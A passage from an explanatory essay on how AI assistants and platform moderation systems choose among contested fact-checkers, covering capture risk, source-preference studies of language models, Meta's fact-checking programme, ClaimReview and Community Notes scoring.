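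Abstention means telling the user that fact-checkers disagree, or that the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. This is right when it is true, but if a system abstains whenever two fact-checkers disagree, anyone who can set up a website can stop it from reaching a conclusion. War on Fakes could have kept such a system from concluding that Russian soldiers were guilty just by publishing a denial. Abstaining can also be dangerous when someone needs to know at once whether an evacuation order is real.

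These policies work best together. The system can use graded weights to calculate a belief, then repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible risks of capture. It should give a definite answer if both results are clear enough, and otherwise describe the dispute and the evidence on each side. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give a definite answer only above 80%. One state fact-checker's denial, at 72%, would not be enough, but a denial that the opposition's fact-checker also supported, at 96%, would be. A list is still useful for fact-checkers that have repeatedly fabricated evidence, though the system should be able to look at any genuine documents they cite.

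### Where the numbers could come from

The developer should estimate error rates from claims that later evidence has settled, such as reports confirmed by a court file, a leaked order or a ministry's own figures. The developer must collect these claims before looking at what the fact-checker said. The sample needs many true claims that the fact-checker's owner would have wanted to deny, and the developer should count these separately.

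Such claims will be scarce. If a fact-checker denied 10 out of 20, its real rate of false denials could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If it also denies 90% of false claims, its ratio could be anywhere from 3.3 down to 1.2. That range is wide, but even 3.3 is too low to treat its denials as strong evidence.

With even fewer cases, a developer can add some imaginary ones so that a handful of real cases doesn't dominate. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software for the Dawid–Skene method that by default adds the equivalent of eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct. If a fact-checker has wrongly denied three true claims out of three, its accuracy on true claims is 0% by a simple count, but 44% with the eight imaginary ratings included. After 30 wrong denials out of 30, the estimate would fall to 13%, because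 the real cases would far outnumber the imaginary ones.

A developer can make a first estimate of the risk of capture from a fact-checker's ownership, editorial control and certification. For a state-owned fact-checker, the starting estimate could be the share of well-documented state-owned fact-checkers that usually denied true reports about their owners. A fact-checker with an IFCN certificate and no government funding would start lower, but not at zero. The estimate for shared capture would come from company registers and from the staff and funders that fact-checkers have in common.

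The weights don't have to be exact. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) identify conditions in which people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach accurate beliefs. In their later paper, they explain that this happens when there is a lot of evidence, its pieces are independent, and people are right about which side each piece supports. The last two conditions are in doubt when fact-checkers are contested. A developer with limited time should therefore find out which fact-checkers share an owner or a source before working out whether a ratio is 2 or 3.

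## How AI assistants choose and present sources

Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant whether India planned to make smartphone companies hand over their source code, the story that set Reuters against PIB and Channeliam. Even if no developer has told the assistant how far to trust each of them, it can end up favouring one at any of five steps:

1. The assistant turns the question into search terms. A search for "source code report fake" will mostly find fact-checks, while "India phone security rules" will mostly find news.
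2. A search engine retrieves matching pages. Publishers that block AI companies' crawlers can drop out here, however reliable they are.
3. The system ranks the pages, and the model usually reads only the first few. A developer can openly add source ratings at this step. Otherwise the order depends on things like relevance and popularity, which favour some sources by default.
4. The model reads the pages. If they conflict, it may follow the developer's instructions about sources, or habits it picked up in training.
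5. The assistant cites some of the pages. "Two fact-checkers say the report is false" would be accurate here, but it would hide the fact that both relied on the government.

### What the search finds

Most chatbot mistakes about the day's news seem to happen during the search, before the model weighs one source against another. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services. The best chatbots got about 95% of the multiple-choice questions right. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from searches that found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, the chatbot found a page on the same topic with different facts and answered from that. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer.

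Accuracy averaged 79.3% in Hindi and about 90% everywhere else. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A chatbot could therefore answer a question about a local rumour from a general English page without retrieving a good Hindi fact-check of it. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

Legal disputes also affect which sources AI assistants cite. xAI's Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC asks AI companies not to crawl its site and has threatened to sue those that ignore it, so Stanford HAI thinks the gap largely reflects which companies comply. An assistant that never cites a particular fact-checker may likewise have no access to it. Some certified fact-checkers block AI crawlers, while a government that wants people to read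 its denials has a reason to allow them.

The language of the question can matter even more. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined answers that cited domestic news outlets when people in 16 countries questioned assistants in their national language. The assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations for questions in the national language and 6.0% for questions in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference, and questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

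The state-controlled outlets' share of citations almost exactly matched their share of traffic, while the commercial outlets got only 61% of what their traffic would predict. This doesn't show that the models trust state media more, because commercial publishers may simply block crawlers or charge for access more often. When Carragher compared whole countries, only ten had enough data, and the result wasn't statistically significant. State funding didn't help the broadcaster RÚV, Iceland's most widely used news source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that the system it studied never cited RÚV in 287 answers based on web searches.

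Some of the pages that assistants find were written by AI rather than by a reporter. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that AI generated about 16% of the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited on politics, health and the environment. If several such pages paraphrase one press release, a model may treat the repetition as wide agreement.

A question can also contain a mistake. The Stanford team changed one detail in some questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the false details but still gave the right answer only 55% of the time. The question "Why did Reuters invent the source code story?" contains the same kind of mistake, since nobody has shown that Reuters invented anything.

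### Which source the model believes

When two pages conflict, a model may follow one of them just because of who published it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated this effect by inventing both the facts and the sources, so that models could not have learned about either in training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media accounts, then asked 13 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, which of two answers was right.

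The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the answer:

preference for source A over source B = P(A's answer, with both sources named) − P(A's answer, with no sources named)

If a model gives table A's answer a 50% chance when neither table has a source, and 65% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to an individual, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair of tables in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

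Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, with individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual source. Every model favoured a table with any named source, even a random username, over one marked "No source available". All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

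Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to discover these preferences. When the researchers did so without showing any conflicting tables, the models' replies significantly contradicted their earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Most models also chose the option "Can't be answered" less than half the time, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

Repetition was enough to reverse the models' ranking of sources. In one test, a government agency gave one answer and two social media users gave another in two identical tables. All 13 models favoured the users' answer, and preferences shifted by 34 points on average. Repeating a single user's table had almost the same effect (30 points), although it added no new source. But naming both users above a single table shifted preferences by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the agency's answer. The models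 gave much more weight to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it, when they should do the reverse.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the original preferences between sources. A developer can also delete duplicate pages before the model reads them, but that is hard when the same denial is worded differently on each page.

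The study did not test fact-checkers, so its results don't show how any model would treat PIB. The government agencies in the study were also well placed to know the answers. For facts about people, the source could be a civil registry, which is a better authority on a birth date than a social media user. But a model may carry this sensible preference over to claims that embarrass the government. It could then favour PIB's denial over Reuters's report because PIB is official, even though its official status is the reason to doubt it on this subject. Schuster and colleagues consider institutional trust generally good, but they acknowledge that interest groups can capture institutions.

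The 13 models are also much weaker than today's best assistants, and they had to answer in English without reasoning step by step. Newer models may do better. Still, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) also found that models relied on shortcuts when evidence conflicted, following the most recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. That is often sensible, since facts change, but a ministry could exploit it by repeating an old denial under a new date.

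### What assistants cite

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants, through their ordinary websites, on 100 false or misleading claims about health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers asked about each claim in six ways, three as somebody checking it and three as somebody who believed it.

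| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Rated sources judged credible | Conversations citing a fact-checker | Statements the cited sources supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 90% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 63% | 74% |

These assistants clearly rely heavily on fact-checkers, though the test exaggerates how much. Every claim in the test came from a published fact-check, so there was always one to find, but most rumours have no published fact-check.

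Only about 1% to 2% of the rated sources had low credibility. But the assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. An assistant may cite a low-credibility source to refute it, so Vykopal and colleagues also checked which sources supported each statement. They found that low-credibility sources supported fewer than 2% of statements for every assistant.

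Their definition of credibility is ill-suited to contested fact-checkers because it relies mainly on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and counts government websites as credible. An assistant that relied on a ministry's false denial could therefore score just as well as one that cited the documents disproving it.

Newer models have better tools, but good sources still don't guarantee a correct answer. In May 2026, *NewsBench* put 3,135 questions about politics to four models with web search, all of which now have successors:

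| Model | Answers with no false claim found | Source quality (out of 100) | Answers judged neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 81.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 78.8 | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 74.3 | 75% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 73.7 | 70% |

Claude cited the best sources but made a false claim in 41% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Part of the gap was because Claude made more claims per answer (17 against 14). The AI judge that checked for false claims ran on OpenAI's models, as GPT-5.5 does, so it may have shared some of GPT-5.5's mistakes and missed them. Among answers that failed the neutrality test in a clear political direction, Grok's mostly leaned right and the other three assistants' mostly leaned left.

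*NewsBench* lowers a source's score if a state controls its editorial decisions. Its rules classify Al Jazeera and RT as state-controlled, and the BBC and DW as independent despite their public funding. The experts who applied the rules agreed almost perfectly on a first set of sources (0.93 on a scale similar to kappa) but less well on a second (0.69). The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be partly due to chance. The rules also exempt government websites that publish official records. PIB Fact Check is neither a news outlet nor a publisher of official records, so two careful experts could easily classify it differently.

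Many readers never learn which sources an answer relies on. Wack and Warren examined about 30,000 replies that Grok gave in January and February 2026 to people on X who asked whether a post was true. They found that 30.4% of the replies named or linked to a source, 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. In replies that didn't name or link to a source, readers couldn't tell whether the verdict came from a court record, a certified fact-checker or a ministry accused in the post.

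The choice of assistant also changes the verdict. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The two assistants agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one said "true" and the other "false". On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite another version of the study, in which Grok agreed with the humans 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another.

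### Copying a verdict or checking its evidence

An assistant that finds a fact-check can repeat the verdict or examine the evidence behind it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact had rated, including more than 6,000 given to every model. Each model had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

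The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which they calculated in two stages. For each of the six ratings, precision is the share of the model's uses of that rating that matched PolitiFact, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the average over the six ratings. A perfect score is 1.

Answering from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning before answering raised scores by only 0.06 on average. With web search, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.50, and 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Google's models gained nothing from search and almost never cited a web page.

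The models performed best when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact articles from a curated database, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that access to the right information limits models more than their ability to reason about it does.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so the model could score very well by finding that summary and copying its verdict. Removing the verdicts from the summaries wouldn't have fully fixed this, because the older model that wrote them had also seen the verdicts and was instructed to focus on each article's main conclusion.

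The study also uses PolitiFact's ratings as the correct answers, so it can't show whether a model would catch a mistake by PolitiFact. If a similar test had been run in late 2020, a model that called Li-Meng Yan's claim about a man-made virus unproven would have scored worse than one that copied PolitiFact's "pants on fire" rating, which PolitiFact later withdrew. A system with a curated database of PIB's fact-checks would presumably reproduce PIB's verdicts just as faithfully, including the wrong one about the 52 apps.

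To test whether a model checks the evidence or copies the fact-checker's verdict, a developer could give it the same evidence with the real verdict, with the opposite verdict and with no verdict. A model that checks the evidence should give the same answer each time. The developer should include cases where the fact-checker was wrong, since otherwise copying the real verdict would always give the right answer.

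Copying a fact-checker's findings is sometimes the best an assistant can do. It can't visit a bombed school or phone a police inspector, and a fact-checker with a good record may have done both. During the 2026 war between Iran and a US–Israeli coalition, a missile killed 160 children and five staff at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. People on X asked Grok about footage from the school, which some posts said came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. The fact-checker Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings.

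ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 560 times that Grok mentioned Factnameh, across 17 languages, before the ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19 publishes Factnameh's work, so it has an interest in showing Factnameh's influence. Factnameh is the only Persian-language signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), so an assistant that accepted only certified fact-checkers could not have compared it with another Persian-language one. The assistant could still have compared the footage with other pictures of the school.

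Some AI assistants changed their answers after the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published its fact-checks. From February 2026, its reporters questioned ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing each fact-check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. In several cases, models that had called a fake image real corrected themselves and cited Full Fact's article. Other errors remained after publication. Grok stopped misquoting New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

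Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so its count is not an error rate. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test didn't reflect ordinary ChatGPT, and that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Both objections could explain many of the errors. Even so, people often ask about a rumour before any fact-checker has published a verdict that an assistant could copy.

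### What developers and the US government ask for

The leading developers have all published instructions about contested subjects, which differ most in how they treat authority. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed its models to take an objective point of view by default, describing the significant views fairly and giving more attention to those with reliable evidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balance on questions that are genuinely contested and plain statements where the evidence is clear. It also instructs Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites.

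The Grok instructions that xAI published in 2025 were more suspicious of sources. xAI told Grok in one version not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media, and in a later one to look for sources from all sides and assume that subjective views in the media are biased. This could protect users from a mistake that many sources share, like the early overconfidence about the origin of Covid-19, but suspicion of every source doesn't help a model choose between Reuters and PIB.

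OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of their models' political bias in late 2025. OpenAI checked answers for signs such as one-sided coverage, and Anthropic compared answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. *NewsBench* criticizes OpenAI for deriving some of its criteria from models' own answers, and both companies for using artificial questions or questions from a narrow range of users. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, which is a more basic limit here because a model can describe both parties in balanced language and still take all its facts from one side's fact-checkers.

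An executive order signed by President Trump in July 2025 requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not favour ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the principles to contracts.

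Neither principle ranks sources or fact-checkers. A model could comply with an answer that describes the disagreement between Reuters and the Indian government and what each relies on. The rules are harder to apply to claims about the American government itself, because the government, as the customer, decides whether a model is neutral and is also a party to the dispute. The Bombay High Court heard the same objection to India's fact-check unit. The American rules are milder, since they cover only what agencies buy, but a company that wants federal contracts still has a reason to avoid answers that annoy the administration.

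### Four ways to present a dispute

An assistant can tell the user which side is right, and this is the most useful answer when the evidence is good enough. If a user asks today whether the Uttar Pradesh police told staff to delete 52 Chinese apps, the assistant should say yes, because the force's inspector general confirmed it. It should mention PIB's contrary verdict only after that, if at all.

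When the evidence is weaker, the assistant can attribute each verdict and disclose the fact-checker's relevant ties. "PIB Fact Check, which is part of the Indian government, denies this" is only a few words longer than "fact-checkers deny this", and it includes the most important fact about the denial. The same applies to certified fact-checkers. If a claim is about Meta and the fact-checker gets most of its income from Meta, the answer should say so. But listing every grant a fact-checker ever received would make the relevant ties harder to notice.

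Disclosure can also backfire. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by AI models made people's beliefs more accurate. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Some readers will probably also judge a fact-check solely by a label such as "government" or "Meta-funded". The assistant's answer should therefore describe the evidence too, so that readers can judge more than the name.

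A third option is to show competing accounts. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) argues that AI should rule less on what is true and do more to help people explore how different sides understand an event. He worries that each country will build AI models that confirm its own version of reality, and he thinks a system that issues final verdicts is especially easy for an authoritarian state to take over. He proposes that AI give layered answers that separate verifiable claims, contested interpretations, and underlying assumptions.

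One of Asmolov's examples shows why the layers could help. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian regime presented AI-altered protest images as evidence that the protests were staged. A single verdict of "altered" would be correct but would help the regime. An assistant giving a layered answer could say that the image is altered but that this doesn't show the protest was staged, and then describe what other evidence of the protest exists.

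One objection is that placing a documented claim beside a bare denial creates false balance, because it makes the denial look stronger than it is. Asmolov replies that accepting several interpretations doesn't make all claims equally valid or evidence irrelevant, and that the layers separate disagreement from misinformation.

That reply works for interpretations, such as whether a policy was cruel or necessary. It works less well for disputed facts, because someone still has to decide what goes in the layer of verified facts, and a government will want its own verdicts there. Asmolov's design therefore still requires adjudication, but only of narrower questions. He says the idea is largely untested.

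An assistant can avoid most false balance by giving each account space in proportion to its evidence. A bare denial needs one sentence, but if a document is offered in support, the assistant should describe it. The assistant should also say which account the evidence favours. If the GFCN misreports a survey, as it did with one on Romania, the assistant should say so.

The last option is to abstain, which is honest when nothing useful is known but can also be a form of censorship. Asmolov describes journalists' tests in which Russian chatbots often declined to discuss sensitive topics, citing temporary restrictions or neutrality. An assistant that abstains should say what it looked for and what evidence would settle the question, so that users can tell whether the evidence is missing or the subject is forbidden.

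### A model answer

The evidence about India's smartphone rules is too thin for a firm verdict, but an assistant can still say more than "sources disagree". A good answer to the question at the start of this section would be:

> Reuters reported in January 2026 that India was considering rules that would make smartphone companies hand over their source code. The Indian government denies this through PIB Fact Check, its own fact-checking unit, so the denial is the official position and not an independent check. Channeliam also called the report false, but it relied on PIB's denial. Reuters has stood by its story. I haven't found a draft of the rules or a statement from a phone company that would settle the matter, so I can't confirm that the government considered them. Reuters did not report that India had adopted such a rule.

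The answer treats PIB and Channeliam as one source and mentions PIB's tie to the government next to its denial. Its last sentence matters because a user may have heard a stronger version of the rumour than Reuters reported. An assistant that can open the Reuters article should also say what the report is based on, since a leaked draft would be much stronger evidence than one unnamed official. If the draft became public and contained the requirement, the answer should begin with "yes" and mention PIB's denial later.

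## How moderation pipelines choose and use fact-checkers

An assistant can put a government's denial next to the report it denies and let the user judge. A social media platform also has to decide how many people see the report. Meta's moderation pipeline, the steps by which it finds, judges and labels or demotes posts, relies on certified fact-checkers in most countries. X relies on volunteers who write and rate corrections, and Meta has begun to copy this approach.

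### Meta's programme from certification to appeal

Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the programme outside the United States. A fact-checker can join only if the IFCN or, in Europe, the EFCSN has certified it. The programme is a pure trusted list, because what happens to a post depends on the verdict and not on which partner gave it. PIB could not join, since the IFCN's Code bars government units. But a certified partner could rely on PIB's denial in its own article, and the denial would then affect the post as the partner's verdict.

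Meta's software identifies posts that are likely to be false from how people respond to them, such as by flagging a post as false or commenting that they don't believe it. Fact-checkers can also find posts themselves. Meta may show a suspicious post to fewer people before any fact-checker has reviewed it, so an organised group could slow the spread of a true story just by flagging it.

The fact-checker then investigates and picks one of six ratings. Meta defines the ratings but does not change the fact-checkers' decisions, according to Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*. Each rating has its own consequences:

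| Rating | Notice on the post | Reach in feeds | Allowed in advertisements | Counts towards penalties for repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Yes | Cut sharply | No | Yes |
| Partly False | Yes | Cut less | No | No |
| Missing Context | Yes | Not cut | No | No |
| Satire or True | No, but Facebook adds the fact-check article | Not cut | Yes | No |

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) stated that a "false" rating cut a post's future views by more than 80% on average. Meta now says only that it dramatically reduces the reach of such posts.

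Software then looks for copies of the post and adds the same notice to them. Meta limits this to identical or nearly identical posts, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. The limit is sensible because claim-matching software often pairs different claims, but it also lets a rewritten hoax escape the notice.

When pages and accounts repeatedly share posts rated "false" or "altered", Meta reduces the reach of everything they publish. It also stops recommending them and can stop them from advertising or earning money.

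iMEdD Lab reports that a user can appeal a rating, or have it removed by correcting the post where that is warranted. The appeal normally goes to the fact-checker that issued the rating. This works well for honest mistakes, since the fact-checker knows the case and can fix it quickly, but it is nearly useless if someone with power over the fact-checker dictated the verdict.

Meta exempts opinion and anything that politicians say from its fact-checking programme. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* describes the programme's main target as viral hoaxes with no basis in fact. A good argument for exempting politicians is that a private company should not reduce the reach of candidates whom voters are trying to assess. But the exemption is one-sided when a minister denies a journalist's report, because a fact-checking partner can rate the report "false" but cannot rate the denial.

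### The end of the American programme

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and did so that April. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told Fox News that Community Notes would replace "a handful of so-called experts" with ideologically diverse users.

Elsewhere the programme continues. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts for 2026 at lower funding. (Meta set up and funds the Board, which reviews its moderation decisions.) In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context, and that the Board urged it to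 keep the fact-checkers as well.

Meta says Community Notes now label twice as many posts a day in the United States as its fact-checking programme did. But the notes are mostly on different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

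Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that 1.4 million contributors had produced only about 50,000 published notes in a year and a half, or one for every 28 contributors. These low numbers suggest that a country that switches from fact-checkers to notes will get corrections to different claims, and perhaps few to the ones that fact-checkers considered most harmful, though they don't show that the notes are bad.

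### Why a wrong verdict costs more here

If an assistant wrongly repeats PIB's denial about the 52 apps, it misleads the people who asked, but they can open the sources or ask again and may get a better answer. In Meta's pipeline, one wrong verdict affects everyone who would have seen the post.

Suppose that 300 accounts share Bharat Samachar's picture of the noticeboard, and that each copy would otherwise get another 2,000 views. A partner rates one copy "false" and the software finds the rest. At the 2018 rate, the true story loses 480,000 of its 600,000 views. Bharat Samachar also moves closer to a penalty that would reduce the reach of its next story. Most people who miss the post will never know it existed, so they can't complain. Other fact-checkers are also less likely to come across the evidence.

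A platform should therefore be more certain before demoting a post than an assistant needs to be before answering. If demoting a true post does nine times as much harm as demoting a false one does good, the platform should demote a post only when it is more than 90% sure the post is false. That probability depends partly on how likely the post was to be false before it was checked. If 80% of the posts in the queue are false, a "false" verdict from the fact-checker imagined earlier, with a 10% risk of capture, raises the probability to 95%, which is enough. With a 60% risk of capture, the same verdict raises it only to 86%. The platform could still add a notice that names the fact-checker and links to its article, because people can still see the post if the notice is mistaken.

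Leaving a false post alone also does harm, and a rumour about poisoned vaccines can do a lot of harm in a day. The ratio of nine is only an example, and a platform should set a lower ratio for claims that could get someone killed.

### ClaimReview

Platforms and search engines need verdicts in a form that software can read. ClaimReview, which Google, the Duke Reporters' Lab and others developed in 2015, is a set of labels that a publisher adds to the code of a web page. The labels identify the claim, who made it, who checked it and what the verdict was. The verdict can include words, such as "mostly false", and a number, for example on a scale from 1 (false) to 5 (true).

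ClaimReview is an open format, so anyone can add its labels to their own site without a licence. Google displayed them only if the site was open about its sources and methods and had a corrections policy or a way to report errors. It excluded the sites of parties, campaigns and elected officials. Google assessed sites largely by software and did not vouch for individual verdicts. These conditions would keep out a party's website more reliably than a fact-checker that hides its ties to the party.

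In June 2025, Google announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview verdicts in its main search results, as part of a wider effort to simplify the page. It kept Fact Check Explorer, its separate search tool for fact-checks. Fact-checkers lost a prominent way to reach ordinary readers, but developers can still collect and use the ClaimReview labels.

Such a developer has to decide which fact-checkers to trust, because ClaimReview makes every verdict look equally official. If PIB and Alt News both labelled their articles on the 52 apps, a database would hold one "false" and one "true" in the same format. Neither entry would show that Alt News had spoken to the inspector general. A developer should use the labels to find articles on the same claim, then have the system read the articles.

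### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users sign up without certification, write short notes with sources on posts they think are misleading, and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everybody only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta built its version from X's published code.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give the basic model:

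rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The product at the end is the part of the rating that a shared outlook explains. The remaining approval goes into the note term, which determines whether X shows the note. The software estimates all these numbers by finding the values that best reproduce past ratings, without any data on anyone's politics.

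Count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the rater terms are zero, and raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Eight raters from the first camp call a note helpful and two from the second call it unhelpful. The model then has to satisfy

1 = 0.5 + note term + note's viewpoint

0 = 0.5 + note term − note's viewpoint

The solution is a note term of 0 and a note viewpoint of 0.5. The note has 80% approval, but the model attributes all of it to the first camp's viewpoint. If the two raters from the second camp had also rated the note "helpful", the note term would have been 0.5 and the note viewpoint 0.

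X's public documentation sets the basic threshold for display at a note term of 0.40. Meta does not publish its threshold. The software pulls every estimate towards zero until there is enough evidence. If this pull equals one extra neutral rating, unanimous approval from ten raters across both camps gives 5 ÷ 11, or 0.45, which is enough for the note to appear, while three such raters give 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375, which is too low. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs about ten ratings in practice.

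The score measures whether people from both camps find a note helpful, not whether it is true, though notes that score well are often accurate. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, cite a 2024 study in which Matthew Allen and others judged 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But a note can pass while repeating a false belief that both camps share, or fail because one camp dislikes a true correction. The Oversight Board cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it.

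The model places viewpoints on a single scale, which it fits to whichever division best explains the ratings. An expert told the Board that this division might be over support for a football star rather than between left and right. In a country divided by religion, caste and language, two large groups could agree on a note that is unfair to a smaller one, and the software would count this as agreement across a divide.

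Organised raters can also remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had been visible on X but lost its "helpful" status after about a day. New accounts are a particular weakness because the model treats a rater with no history as neutral.

Goyal and colleagues propose multiplying each note term by a measure of how well the rater has tracked note quality in the past. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. Their version matched the existing model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less. But like the methods that the five fact-checkers in the ministry example defeated, it estimates raters' reliability from the ratings themselves, with no outside source of truth, so a large enough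 group with a patient leader might still be rated as reliable.

### Fact-checkers return through the citations

Community Notes must cite a source, and many writers cite fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) examined 664,000 English notes written between 2021 and January 2025. At least 5% linked to a fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. Links to fact-checkers were about twice as common in notes on conspiracy theories and other broad narratives, which are hard to refute in a couple of sentences.

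Maldita.es' *Faster and more useful* (2025) counted only certified fact-checkers, across all languages, and found them cited in one of every 27 Community Notes proposed on X in 2024. This made them the third most cited source, after X itself and Wikipedia. X published 12% of the notes that cited them, compared with 8.3% of all notes, according to heise online's *Fact checkers accelerate Community Notes on X*. These notes also appeared 90 minutes earlier.

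Maldita is itself a certified fact-checker, so it benefits from this finding. The figures also don't show that the links caused the notes to succeed, since fact-checkers tend to choose clearly false claims, and notes on such claims would do well anyway. Borenstein and colleagues go too far in concluding that good notes can't be produced without professional fact-checkers, since 93% of the helpful notes didn't link to one. Some of the people who wrote those notes may, however, have read a fact-check and cited its sources instead.

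A platform that drops its list of certified fact-checkers leaves note writers and raters to decide whom to trust. Writers are free to cite Alt News, PIB or the GFCN, and raters may not know how these sources differ. Raters are a safeguard when they disagree about the source. An Indian note citing PIB against an opposition politician would probably fail for lack of opposition support. But a note citing PIB against a Pakistani claim might win support from both of India's main political camps, whether or not PIB was right.

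### Notes written by AI

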